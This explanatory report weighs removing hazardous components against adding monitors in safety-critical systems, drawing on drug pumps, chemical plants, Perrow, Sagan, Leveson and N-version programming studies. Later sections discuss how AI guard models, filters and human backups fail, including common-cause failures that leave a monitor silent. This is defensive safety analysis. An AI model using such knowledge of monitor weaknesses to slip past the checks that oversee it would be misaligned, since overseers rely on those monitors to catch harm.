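# Removing components or adding monitors: which makes safety-critical AI systems safer

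## What is being compared

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Ventilators, chemical reactors and car brakes are old examples. Newer examples include surgical robots, self-driving cars and AI agents that run commands on a company's computers. These contain a learned model, which is software that got its behaviour from training data. Most safety-critical systems have some part that is both useful and dangerous. Designers can remove that part, keep it but limit what it can do, or leave it as it is and add a monitor that watches it and steps in.

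Removing a component prevents it from failing, but also removes any benefit it provided. Chemical engineers have called the practice of designing hazards out of a system "inherently safer design" since about the late 1970s. Dennis Hendershot acknowledges in an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) that the property that makes a material dangerous can be the one that makes it useful. Whether removal or monitoring reduces harm more therefore depends on the system.

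### One pump, four designs

A hypothetical hospital pump delivers norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, to patients in intensive care. A learned module reads the patient's blood pressure from a catheter in an artery and adjusts the dose every few seconds. It usually does this faster and more evenly than a busy nurse could, but occasionally, with an unusual patient, it sets a badly wrong dose.

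Real systems similar to the pump have been tested. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, tried an automatic controller for norepinephrine and a pressure-lowering drug on two anaesthetised pigs. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, reviewed similar systems that hospitals have tried on patients. Those controllers follow rules or formulas that engineers wrote. A learned module goes a step further, and the US regulator, the FDA, gives little guidance on it. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency.

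The hospital has four options. It can leave the pump as it is. It can remove the module and go back to fixed doses, which a nurse changes by hand. It can restrict the module to a narrow range of doses, such as 6 to 10 micrograms a minute for a patient whose doctor prescribed 8. Or it can leave the module unrestricted and add a monitor, a separate program that stops the pump when the dose or the pressure looks dangerous.

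A component is any part of the system that someone can identify and change. The pump's components include the sensor, the module, the motor, and the permission to change a dose without a nurse's confirmation. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes this definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who adds that the harm should follow under worst-case conditions around the system. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard on managing the risks of such devices, uses "hazard" more loosely to mean any potential source of harm. The pump's main hazard is a dose that is wrong for the patient at that moment. The module can cause this, but so can a kinked tube, which can still occur after the module is removed.

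A safeguard is anything meant to prevent or limit harm from another part of the system. The narrow dose range needs a safeguard to enforce it, and a motor that physically cannot turn faster restricts the pump more than a software limit that a nurse can dismiss. Many hospital pumps already have software dose limits, which staff call guardrails and can often override. Sriram and colleagues cite a multicentre study that found errors in 60% of infusions from such pumps, including bypassed limits and wrongly entered concentrations, though most of the errors did no harm.

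A monitor is a safeguard that observes another component and raises an alarm, blocks an action or starts a fallback. An interlock makes an action impossible unless a set condition holds. For example, the pump's motor gets no power while the door over the syringe is open. A monitor's error can be a miss, such as doing nothing when the module triples the dose, or a false alarm, such as stopping the pump because the patient coughed and the pressure signal jumped.

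False alarms on this pump can be dangerous because norepinephrine wears off quickly, so a patient who depends on it can lose blood pressure soon after the pump stops. In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, the FDA asks manufacturers to address hazards that a safety mechanism itself causes, such as by acting too late or for too long. It also names nuisance alarms as a reason users ignore real ones.

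That is why the monitor needs a fallback, a simpler component that takes over when the main one looks unsafe. Sriram and colleagues suggest a fixed infusion rate within set limits, with loud alarms to alert staff. The hospital would also get fixed dosing if it removed the module, so a monitored pump includes the simpler pump and works like it during an alarm. The nurses who then take over may be out of practice. The FDA lists complacency and loss of skill among the hazards of automation.

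A system is not necessarily safe after its controller drops out. In the home trials pooled in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, two adults with diabetes had severe low blood sugar during the period with an automatic insulin controller. Both episodes came after the wireless link to the pump failed and the controller stopped working. Exercise probably contributed to one and a user's mistake to the other, so the dropout was at most part of the cause.

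A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or condition disables several components together. Suppose a nurse lowers the pressure sensor while moving the patient, so that it reads too high. The module receives a healthy reading and cuts the drug, and a monitor that uses the same sensor stays silent. Something similar happens in hospitals without any automation. Sriram and colleagues cite an earlier study of 10,518 reports in an anaesthesia database. In six of them, a sensor at the wrong height gave false readings, and in one of those six, the patient's low pressure went unnoticed and several organs failed. A second sensor would protect the monitor from this fault, but a second program reading the first sensor would not.

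### Two acts that both go by the name of simplification

Suppose the hospital's engineers want a simpler pump. They could remove the learned module, or they could remove the hardware limit on motor speed because the module never reached it in a year of testing. Either change leaves fewer parts to maintain and a shorter manual. Nobody would notice the difference in ordinary use, but removing the module eliminates the risk that it will set a dangerous dose, whereas removing the limit takes away protection against an existing hazard.

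The standard example of the second kind is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses. Its maker trusted the computer to control and monitor the hardware and, as Leveson recounts in *Safeware*, decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms and interlocks. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that an older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that played a part in the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited what the error could do. After the accidents, the maker added a circuit, independent of the software, that cuts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. Leveson and Turner liken the circuit to an interlock, but it works by observing the beam, as a monitor does, so there is no sharp line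 between interlocks and monitors.

One example of the first kind comes from the blood-pressure systems. DIVA automatically chooses between two pressure-raising drugs for obstetric patients. Its developers built an advanced version, ADIVA, with an extra layer that sped up or slowed down each injection according to the trend in the pressure. Felippe and colleagues report that control got worse. The typical gap between actual and target pressure was 13.1% with the extra layer and 9.5% without it. They suspect that the layer was reacting to noise in the signal from a finger cuff. Going back to DIVA would remove a function without making control worse, at least on that measure.

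Arguments for simplicity often confuse removing a part that can cause harm with removing one that limits it. A workable test is to imagine the rest of the system at its worst and ask whether the part would help or do harm. If the sensor is misreading and the nurse is out of the room, the learned module makes things worse and the speed limit makes them better.

### What "safer" has to mean

The module also helps patients when nothing is broken, and a measure of safety has to include that. When the hospital removes it, some patients spend longer with dangerously low pressure, because a nurse notices later and corrects it more slowly. The lost benefit is the harm that results when a removed component no longer does its useful work.

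A fair measure is the expected harm for the same service, with the likelihood of each injury weighted by its severity. "The same service" means treating the same kinds of patient for the same length of time. Without that condition, a pump that is never used would rank as the safest, and a monitor that keeps the module switched off half the day would be credited with preventing errors that the module had no chance to make. The invented figures below count serious injuries per 10,000 patient-days and treat all injuries as equally severe.

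| Design | Wrong automatic doses | Needless stops | Other harm from wrong pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pump alone | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Remove the module | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Restrict the module | 6 | 0 | 50 | 56 |
| Add a monitor | 4 | 8 | 30 | 42 |

A log of device failures would include only the first two columns. By that count, removal is safest, with 0 injuries compared with 12 for the monitored pump and 20 for the pump as it stands. But removal causes the most total harm, because its third column adds 60 injuries from losing the pump's benefit. These injuries look like patients' illnesses getting worse rather than device failures.

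Different figures would reverse the ranking. Removal is safer than leaving the pump alone if the lost benefit is below 20 injuries, and safer than adding the monitor if it is below 12. The lost benefit might be that small on a ward with one nurse per patient, or if the module was never much better than the nurses.

Studies of medical devices indicate how much benefit can be lost by removing an automatic controller. For blood pressure, Felippe and colleagues report low pressure less than 2% of the time under one family of automatic controllers and 12–26% under manual control. The gap is large, but time at low pressure is only an indirect measure of injury, and these controllers had the best sensors, placed in the artery itself. *Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery* provides randomised figures for insulin pumps. In that study, 60 adults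 spent one period with an automatic controller and another with ordinary pump treatment. They had 377 episodes of low blood sugar with the controller and 662 without it. Removing the controller would therefore have meant about 75% more episodes, and a failure log would not have recorded the additional ones.

Counting too few kinds of harm can also make automation look safer than it is. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared young people with and without automatic insulin control. Those with it had fewer comas from low blood sugar but more ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin. Sriram and colleagues attribute such cases to faulty infusion sets (the tubing and needle) rather than to the control algorithm. A count of algorithm errors alone would therefore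 leave them out, even though they also harm patients. Dobbe cites Leveson's more general point that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Raw totals also mislead because they depend partly on how widely a device is used. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, note that reports of adverse events with medical devices have risen as the technology and its market have grown. A popular pump can therefore collect more reports than a worse one that few hospitals buy. Totals don't show how severe the events were either. In the trials covered by *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, 60% of very young children with automatic control had some adverse event, compared with 32% with standard care. But no trial showed more low blood sugar with automation, and the most serious events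 were not concentrated in either group.

### The evidence, and why it is mostly indirect

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice, and each would show something different about the pump. Engineering arguments start from what the parts can and cannot do. Reliability mathematics is used to calculate how often the module and its monitor will fail together, given failure rates for each. Randomised trials compare groups of patients and are best at detecting lost benefit. Operating records cover far more patients than trials do, but lack a fair comparison group. Accident investigations explain in detail how one series of failures happened, but provide little evidence of how many similar accidents a safeguard prevented. Researchers can run the same language model or AI agent many times with and without a part, which no hospital can do with a patient, but the test tasks may not resemble real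 use.

Very little of this research compares removal with monitoring directly. Trials usually compare automation with ordinary care. EMJ's *Automated Insulin Delivery for Type 1 Diabetes Proves Effective for Older Adults* describes a typical one, which compared automated insulin delivery with a standard pump and a glucose sensor. Such a trial helps a hospital decide whether to use a controller, but doesn't measure what a separate monitor on that controller would add. Sriram and colleagues are at an earlier stage and have not yet compared their controller with human operators.

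Part of the reason is that a trial would need roughly 112,000 patient-days in each group to distinguish the monitored pump's 42 injuries per 10,000 patient-days from the unguarded pump's 50 by the usual statistical standards. Even that figure assumes that each day is independent of the others. Researchers therefore measure blood pressure or blood sugar, which change in every patient, rather than the rare failures that monitors are meant to catch. Felippe and colleagues complain that studies in their field report failures less often than benefits and rarely quantify how often staff had to take over. Ethical concerns limit the options further. A hospital that knows its module sometimes sets a dangerously wrong dose can hardly justify assigning patients to the unguarded version, and withdrawing a device that helps most of its users is no easier to justify. Leveson and Turner thought that science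 and engineering alone could not settle when a regulator should forbid a device that also saves lives.

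## The case for removing hazards first, and the replies

Because there are so few direct comparisons, engineers have argued mostly from principle and from long experience of accidents. The best-known argument for removal comes from the chemical industry.

### Kletz and the chemical plant

In 1974 a plant at Flixborough, England, leaked a cloud of flammable vapour that exploded and killed 28 people. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a raw material for nylon. Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI, asked why such plants held so much hot liquid. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he traces the problem to an inefficient reaction. Only a small share of the raw material reacted on each pass, so the plant had to recirculate the rest and needed a large stock to keep running. The liquid was under pressure and above its normal boiling point, so any leak turned into vapour and spray.

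Designers usually looked for hazards and then added equipment to control them. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether they needed the hazard at all, and summed up the idea as "what you don't have, can't leak". The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, in India, strengthened the case. The toxic chemical that leaked was an intermediate, made in one step and used up in a later one, and storing it was convenient but not essential.

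AIChE groups the ways of removing hazards into four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. To minimise, a plant can replace a large reaction vessel with a long thin tube. Kletz cites an estimate that 20,000 tonnes of product a year could in theory flow through a tube 5 cm wide. If the tube breaks, its narrow bore limits the leak, and closing a valve stops it. To substitute, a plant can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. A faulty doser can add too much sulphuric acid, but surplus carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve.

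Moderating means keeping the material in a milder state, for example by diluting or chilling it. Ammonia leaks more slowly from a cold tank at ordinary pressure than from a warm, pressurised one. Simplifying means leaving out whatever the plant doesn't need. Kletz points out that a tank with translucent plastic walls may need no level gauge, because the operator can see how full it is.

Some of these examples, such as the thin tube and the cold tank, limit a hazard without removing it entirely. The translucent tank does without a monitor, the level gauge, but the operator can still see the danger and no longer depends on an instrument that may be broken.

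Kletz preferred such measures because fewer things have to keep working. A water spray stops a fire only if someone or something turns it on and the valves open. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that doesn't burn needs neither the spray nor the insulation. AIChE calls the spray an active measure and the insulation a passive one, and groups procedures such as training and emergency plans separately. It considers inherent and passive measures the most reliable but says a plant needs all four kinds.

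Kletz applied the same reasoning to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Most water-cooled reactors need pumps to carry heat away, even after shutdown, so their designers add one emergency cooling system after another. At Three Mile Island, the layout kept the water from circulating by itself, because the core sat only slightly below the steam generator and steam collected in loops of pipe and blocked the flow. With a better layout, natural circulation could remove a quarter of the heat that the reactor produces at full power, which is more than the 6% or so that the fuel gives off after shutdown.

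### When removal moves the hazard

The main objection to Kletz is that removing a hazard from one place can move it to another. AIChE accepts that any change that reduces one hazard affects others and may create new ones, so a process can be inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards. For instance, a factory that halves its store of chlorine needs twice as many deliveries, and chlorine can leak each time someone connects a hose.

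Kletz conceded the point for some of the designs he favoured. One was Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation, which holds less liquid than an ordinary column but has more moving parts. Another was curing paints and glues with ultraviolet light or electron beams, which removes flammable solvents but introduces harmful radiation. He judged that both would make plants significantly safer on balance, though he gave no figures.

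Removing a hazard can also make a system work less well. Helium purifiers often use a bed of cold carbon, which can explode if too much oxygen gets in. Silica gel can replace the carbon and can't burn, but it adsorbs less. A helium plant can accept that because the lost efficiency costs only money. With the hospital pump, lost efficiency means patients spend more time at a dangerous blood pressure, so the same trade could injure them.

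Kletz argued that designers should try removing hazards first, not that they should remove every one. In a 1978 passage that AIChE reprints, he says he does not want to ban plants with large stocks of dangerous material, because alternatives would take time and might often be impossible, and good design and operation could keep the stocks under control. He objected that designers had given the size of those stocks "no conscious thought". His argument therefore leaves room for monitors where removal is impractical.

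### The order of priority in standards and law

Official rules for machines, medical devices and AI set a similar order, in which designers first remove hazards, then protect people from those that remain, then warn them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explained why in *Safety of machinery* (2003). Safety built into a machine's design tends to last, but "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated", and users may ignore instructions. ISO replaced that edition with *Safety of machinery* (2010), the standard ISO 12100, which merged its parts without technical change.

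ISO defines the first step fairly broadly, as any change to a machine's design or operation that eliminates a hazard or reduces its risk without guards or protective devices. Using a weaker motor would count, while adding a separate device that cuts the power at a certain speed would belong to the second step.

The third edition of ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, has the same structure. Manufacturers must consider inherently safe design and manufacture first, then protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, and then safety information and, where appropriate, training. The hospital pump's manufacturer would therefore ask whether the pump needs the learned module before designing a monitor for that module.

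Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) applies the order to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical and industrial uses. Developers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they then add measures to control the risks they can't eliminate. Finally, they inform the organisations that will use the system and, if necessary, train them. Unlike ISO 12100, the article doesn't exclude protective devices from the first step, so a developer could argue that a built-in output filter is part of the design.

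The 2024 text set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

All these rules are based on expert judgement. ISO says its principles rest on knowledge and experience of machinery and its accidents. A technical committee drafts the text, and at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve it. Nobody in that process measures how many injuries a design change prevents compared with a guard. The three texts also draw on a shared engineering tradition, so they are not three separate findings.

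The rules also fit some systems better than others. ISO tells designers to consider a machine's safety first and its ability to do its job second. The two are easy to separate for a circular saw, because cutting more slowly doesn't itself injure anyone. But the pump's job is to keep a patient's blood pressure safe, so a designer who puts function second may overlook the benefit the patient loses when the pump does less.

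### Perrow: safeguards add interactions

Kletz thought a better layout would have helped at Three Mile Island, but the sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the accident, the industry retrained its staff, improved equipment and modified the design. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow called these steps useful but minor.

Perrow's argument begins with systems whose parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. He calls these interactions complex. Some of these systems are also tightly coupled, which means that trouble in one part quickly spreads to the next. Small faults are common and mostly harmless, but if a complex and tightly coupled system runs for long enough, some of them will combine in a way that nobody planned for. Perrow calls the result a "normal" accident because it follows from how the system is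 built.

Monitors, like other safeguards, have parts that can fail and can interact with the rest of the system. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, typical precautions make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of aircraft engines. A spare engine is useful only if a system detects that another engine has failed, cuts that engine's fuel and adjusts the rudder. That supervising system is then critical too. Giving it a backup would require another supervisor to choose between the two, and so on without end, so at some point a designer has to trust a part that nothing else checks.

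Perrow concluded that society should redesign some technologies and abandon those whose risks outweigh their benefits. Perrow's argument shows that a safeguard can cause accidents, but not that safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent. The investigations discussed later in this report include real cases of accidents caused by safeguards. Downer quotes Perrow himself as writing that two engines are better than one and four better than two.

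Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others answered Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous technology but rarely have serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes their work as partly a reaction to Perrow. Downer reports that Rochlin and colleagues saw backups as one of the main reasons for these organisations' success rather than as a danger, and criticised managers who cut them in the name of efficiency.

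On this view, how well a safeguard works depends on the people around it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) summarise the habits of such organisations, which treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance, make clear who decides, and have people cross-check each other's work while watching for the confusion this can cause. A hospital with those habits might get much more from a pump monitor than one where nurses silence alarms.

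The evidence for this reply is weakened, however, by the researchers' choice of organisations with good records. Other organisations may have had the same habits and still suffered accidents, and a study of successes would miss them. Perrow could also answer that a rare accident may not have happened yet. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a critique from the field of system safety, rejects both positions. It calls Perrow unnecessarily pessimistic and warns that some of the high-reliability advice could lead to accidents.

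### Sagan: three ways for backups to backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could produce less security. Engineers use "redundancy" to mean spare parts or people that can do the same job if one fails. Sagan identified three ways redundancy can backfire.

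The first is a common-mode error, which this report calls a common-cause failure. An added part can introduce a fault that disables the whole system, as when an extra guard secretly works for the attackers. Downer illustrates the problem with an imaginary, very unreliable aircraft. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. If no engine explodes, the plane can fly on just one. The chance of losing the plane is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four. The extra engines almost rule out a total loss of power, but they double the number of engines that can explode. A monitor that can stop the hospital pump adds a similar risk, because each needless stop can hurt a patient.

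The second is shirking. People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as a possible example. It crashed, apparently because switches were fitted upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects the large number of reviewers contributed to the crash, but one case can't confirm that. Shirking doesn't affect software monitors themselves, but a nurse who relies on one may check less carefully.

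The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An operator who knows that a second cut-off exists may run a machine past the first. Norman adds that conscientious workers defeat safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open a locked door. This is one way safeguarding is "violated", in ISO's word.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another's performance. He even adds reasons for concern, such as tired staff and hurried background checks. But he shows that Sagan's conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If the force succeeds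 whenever at least one guard does, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where n is the number of guards and e is the effectiveness of each. That formula gives these results:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

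In the first column, a third guard makes things slightly worse and a sixth makes the force useless. In the last column, every guard helps or does no harm. Bunn finds the multiplying models more plausible, since many sites employ large forces and their managers evidently don't see them collapse. A larger force can also make each guard more effective, because it can require two people to be present for any critical task and because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Bunn proposed settling the matter with data from mock attacks, in which both sides carry harmless weapons similar to those in laser tag.

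Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two. An earlier conference version describes the model in detail. In the model, a site has eight guards and needs ten. Managers notice the gap after a delay and keep hiring until security seems adequate. Without any of Sagan's mechanisms, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

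In the simulation, when more guards also meant more infiltrators, security improved for a while and then fell before reaching its target. Managers responded by hiring even more people, which made the problem worse. Shirking alone wasted money without reducing security, but it deepened the fall that infiltration caused. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security either, but it left the site with so little margin that infiltration could easily cause a collapse. The site avoided the collapse when managers expanded their capacity to supervise as they added guards.

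The result for shirking follows largely from an assumption. In Ghaffarzadegan's model, a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55%, however many colleagues the guard has, so hiring enough guards always makes up for shirking. In Sagan's version, effectiveness can drop to zero. The simulation can show which mechanisms could cause a collapse under stated assumptions, but not how strong they are at a real site. It is also a reason to check what the pump's monitor shares with the module, such as a pressure sensor.

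### Leveson: eliminate hazards at the level of the system

Nancy Leveson agrees with Kletz that hazards should be removed first, but disagrees about where to look for them. She begins with accidents in which every part met its specification. If harm can come from the way sound parts interact, then safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, and a more reliable module or monitor is not enough to make the pump safe. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) presents this systems approach as the way forward for safety engineering.

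By her definition, a hazard is a state that the system should never be in. Dobbe explains that this gives designers more freedom to find a design in which the state can't occur. Where they can't find one, they need controls that keep the system out of that state or bring it back. Removing a component may or may not help. Without its learned module, the pump can still give a massive overdose if a nurse mistypes a number. A syringe with a more dilute solution would limit the overdose whether the module or the nurse made the error, and the module could stay in place. But the syringe would need changing more often, and each change interrupts a drug that wears off quickly.

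Leveson's approach also applies to monitors. She treats anything that steers a system as a controller, and Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system, and a correct model of how the system behaves. Many accidents happen when that model doesn't match reality. The pump's monitor must meet all four conditions, as the module must. If the pressure sensor is at the wrong height, the monitor can't observe the patient's true state. If its programmers assumed that a sudden drop in pressure always means a fault in the module, the monitor may stop the drug when a bleeding patient needs more.

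Another argument for removal is that its protection lasts longer. Leveson holds that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and Dobbe links this to Jens Rasmussen's finding that defences tend to decay, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. A hospital has to keep paying for calibration and staff training to keep its monitor working. A module removed from the pump needs no such upkeep, although a later manager could put it back.

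Leveson's approach makes it hard to weigh one harm against another. She argues that probabilities may not be the best way to understand and communicate risk, partly because they can hide the details of how an accident happens. But a hospital that has listed every dangerous state still has to decide whether to accept a few wrong doses in exchange for better control of blood pressure the rest of the time. To decide, it needs at least rough estimates of how often each harm occurs, which a worst-case analysis doesn't provide.

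### Applying the arguments to AI

Dobbe applies Leveson's lessons to AI, using the example of software that predicts crime. Engineers may correct a bias in the model, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will keep making more arrests there. Those arrests become training data for the next version. The hazard lies in the loop between the software and the police, so a better model doesn't remove it.

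For other hazards, Dobbe recommends restriction. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. The automated control system wasn't designed to identify such a truck. Dobbe suggests either rebuilding the vision system to detect predictable scenes like this one or using it only where its errors can't create a hazard. He also wants safeguards outside the model, because he considers it dangerous to rely on a learned model to contain all its own safety limits. His version of Leveson's approach therefore includes removal, restriction and monitoring. He warns that AI's flexibility makes it hard to specify what a system must never do, which is partly why he considers large language models unsafe by design.

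*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's framework and gives an example that complicates the idea that fewer parts mean fewer surprises. Machine translation used to consist of separate steps, such as identifying parts of speech and looking up words, and developers checked the output of each step. A single neural network now does everything. The system has fewer identifiable parts, but its behaviour is harder to understand, and developers can no longer check the output of each step to catch an error before it spreads.

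Bianchi and colleagues wrote that few systems connected AI models to one another, and they expected no deadly risks from AI soon. The first claim is out of date because AI agents now operate tools and call other models, which is the tight coupling they worried about. They say abandoning AI is not an option. For a car that takes spoken commands through a language model, they propose a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. This would loosen the coupling by slowing the chain of events, but it also adds a safeguard, and a driver who sees the screen 50 times a day may confirm without reading, as Norman's conscientious workers would.

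Kroll and colleagues make the most direct attack on monitors. The AUC in their title stands for "area under the curve", a score for how well a model separates two classes, such as harmful and harmless outputs. They argue that AI companies treat good scores as proof of safety and leave protection to filters and "guard models", which check what another model takes in or produces. A filter can meet its specification while the system around it causes harm. They would prefer designs without the hazardous points, and they think AI research pays too little attention to such designs. For example, an agent that summarises files could be built without permission to delete them.

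Kroll and colleagues are equally sceptical of using a person as the monitor. They consider human backups generally ineffective because someone who only watches a machine becomes complacent and loses track of what it is doing. When the backup fails, the person often takes the blame. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 faced a charge of negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

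Much of what Kroll and colleagues recommend comes from the high-reliability school. They want companies to rehearse failures, investigate near misses and employ critics with real influence over decisions, and they cite Bloomfield and Rushby on the value of doubt in arguments for a system's safety. As evidence that software firms can work this way, they point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large web services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and they delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this discipline accepts "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineering tries to avoid certain losses altogether.

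Past disasters give good reason to doubt that a filter with a high score makes a system safe. They don't show how much harm a particular filter prevents, or whether redesigning the system would prevent more. Redesign is also difficult for general-purpose models because a dangerous property can be the useful one, as in AIChE's example of petrol, which is useful as a fuel because it burns. A language model's skill at finding security flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Removing that skill would protect some systems from attack but leave flaws in others unrepaired.

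## Reliability mathematics: when a monitor is enough

Whether a monitor prevents more harm than a redesign depends partly on how often the main component fails and how often the monitor fails at the same time. Since the 1980s, reactor and aircraft engineers have studied how often both fail together, and they have found a usable answer for one kind of monitor.

### Why engineers can't just multiply the failure rates

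Suppose the pump's learned module sets a dangerous dose on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to respond. Suppose its monitor also fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, meaning that one makes the other no more likely, we can multiply the two rates, and both will fail together once in a million demands. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn against this calculation for software, because two programs generally fail together more often than it predicts.

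Independence is easier to justify for parts that wear out than for software. Two motors that wear out at random will seldom fail in the same minute. Software fails because of design mistakes, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances return. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a second copy of a program is no guarantee against such mistakes, since both copies contain them. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming instead. Several teams separately write their own versions of a program, a computer runs them all, and the system uses the majority output. This relies on the teams making unrelated mistakes.

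Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions the students produced on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million test cases.

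Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

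Versions from the two universities also failed together, so a shared teacher doesn't explain this. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. Others missed one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

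The experiment covered one problem, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already offered an explanation: some demands are hard for every program. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail together on one hard demand in 100, or one demand in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates, even though neither program influences the other.

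In general:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the overall failure probabilities of programs A and B, and θA and θB are their chances of failing on a particular demand. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It is negative when A's hard demands tend to be easy for B, and the two programs then fail together less often than independence predicts. In the example, the covariance is 0.000099 and the product of pA and pB is only 0.000001, so the covariance accounts for almost all the risk that both fail. Engineers can't measure the covariance by testing each program separately, and Littlewood and Rushby say that it is typically unknown and hard to estimate.

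AI coding agents have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and two groups have returned to the question. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In the most common mistake, a program used the circle that passes through three points when it needed the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in all three languages, written by tools from several companies, made this mistake. Knight and Leveson had thought their specification was not at fault, but Ron and colleagues trace some of the newer failures to an ambiguity in it.

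Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting couldn't correct a mistake that two members of a group shared, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

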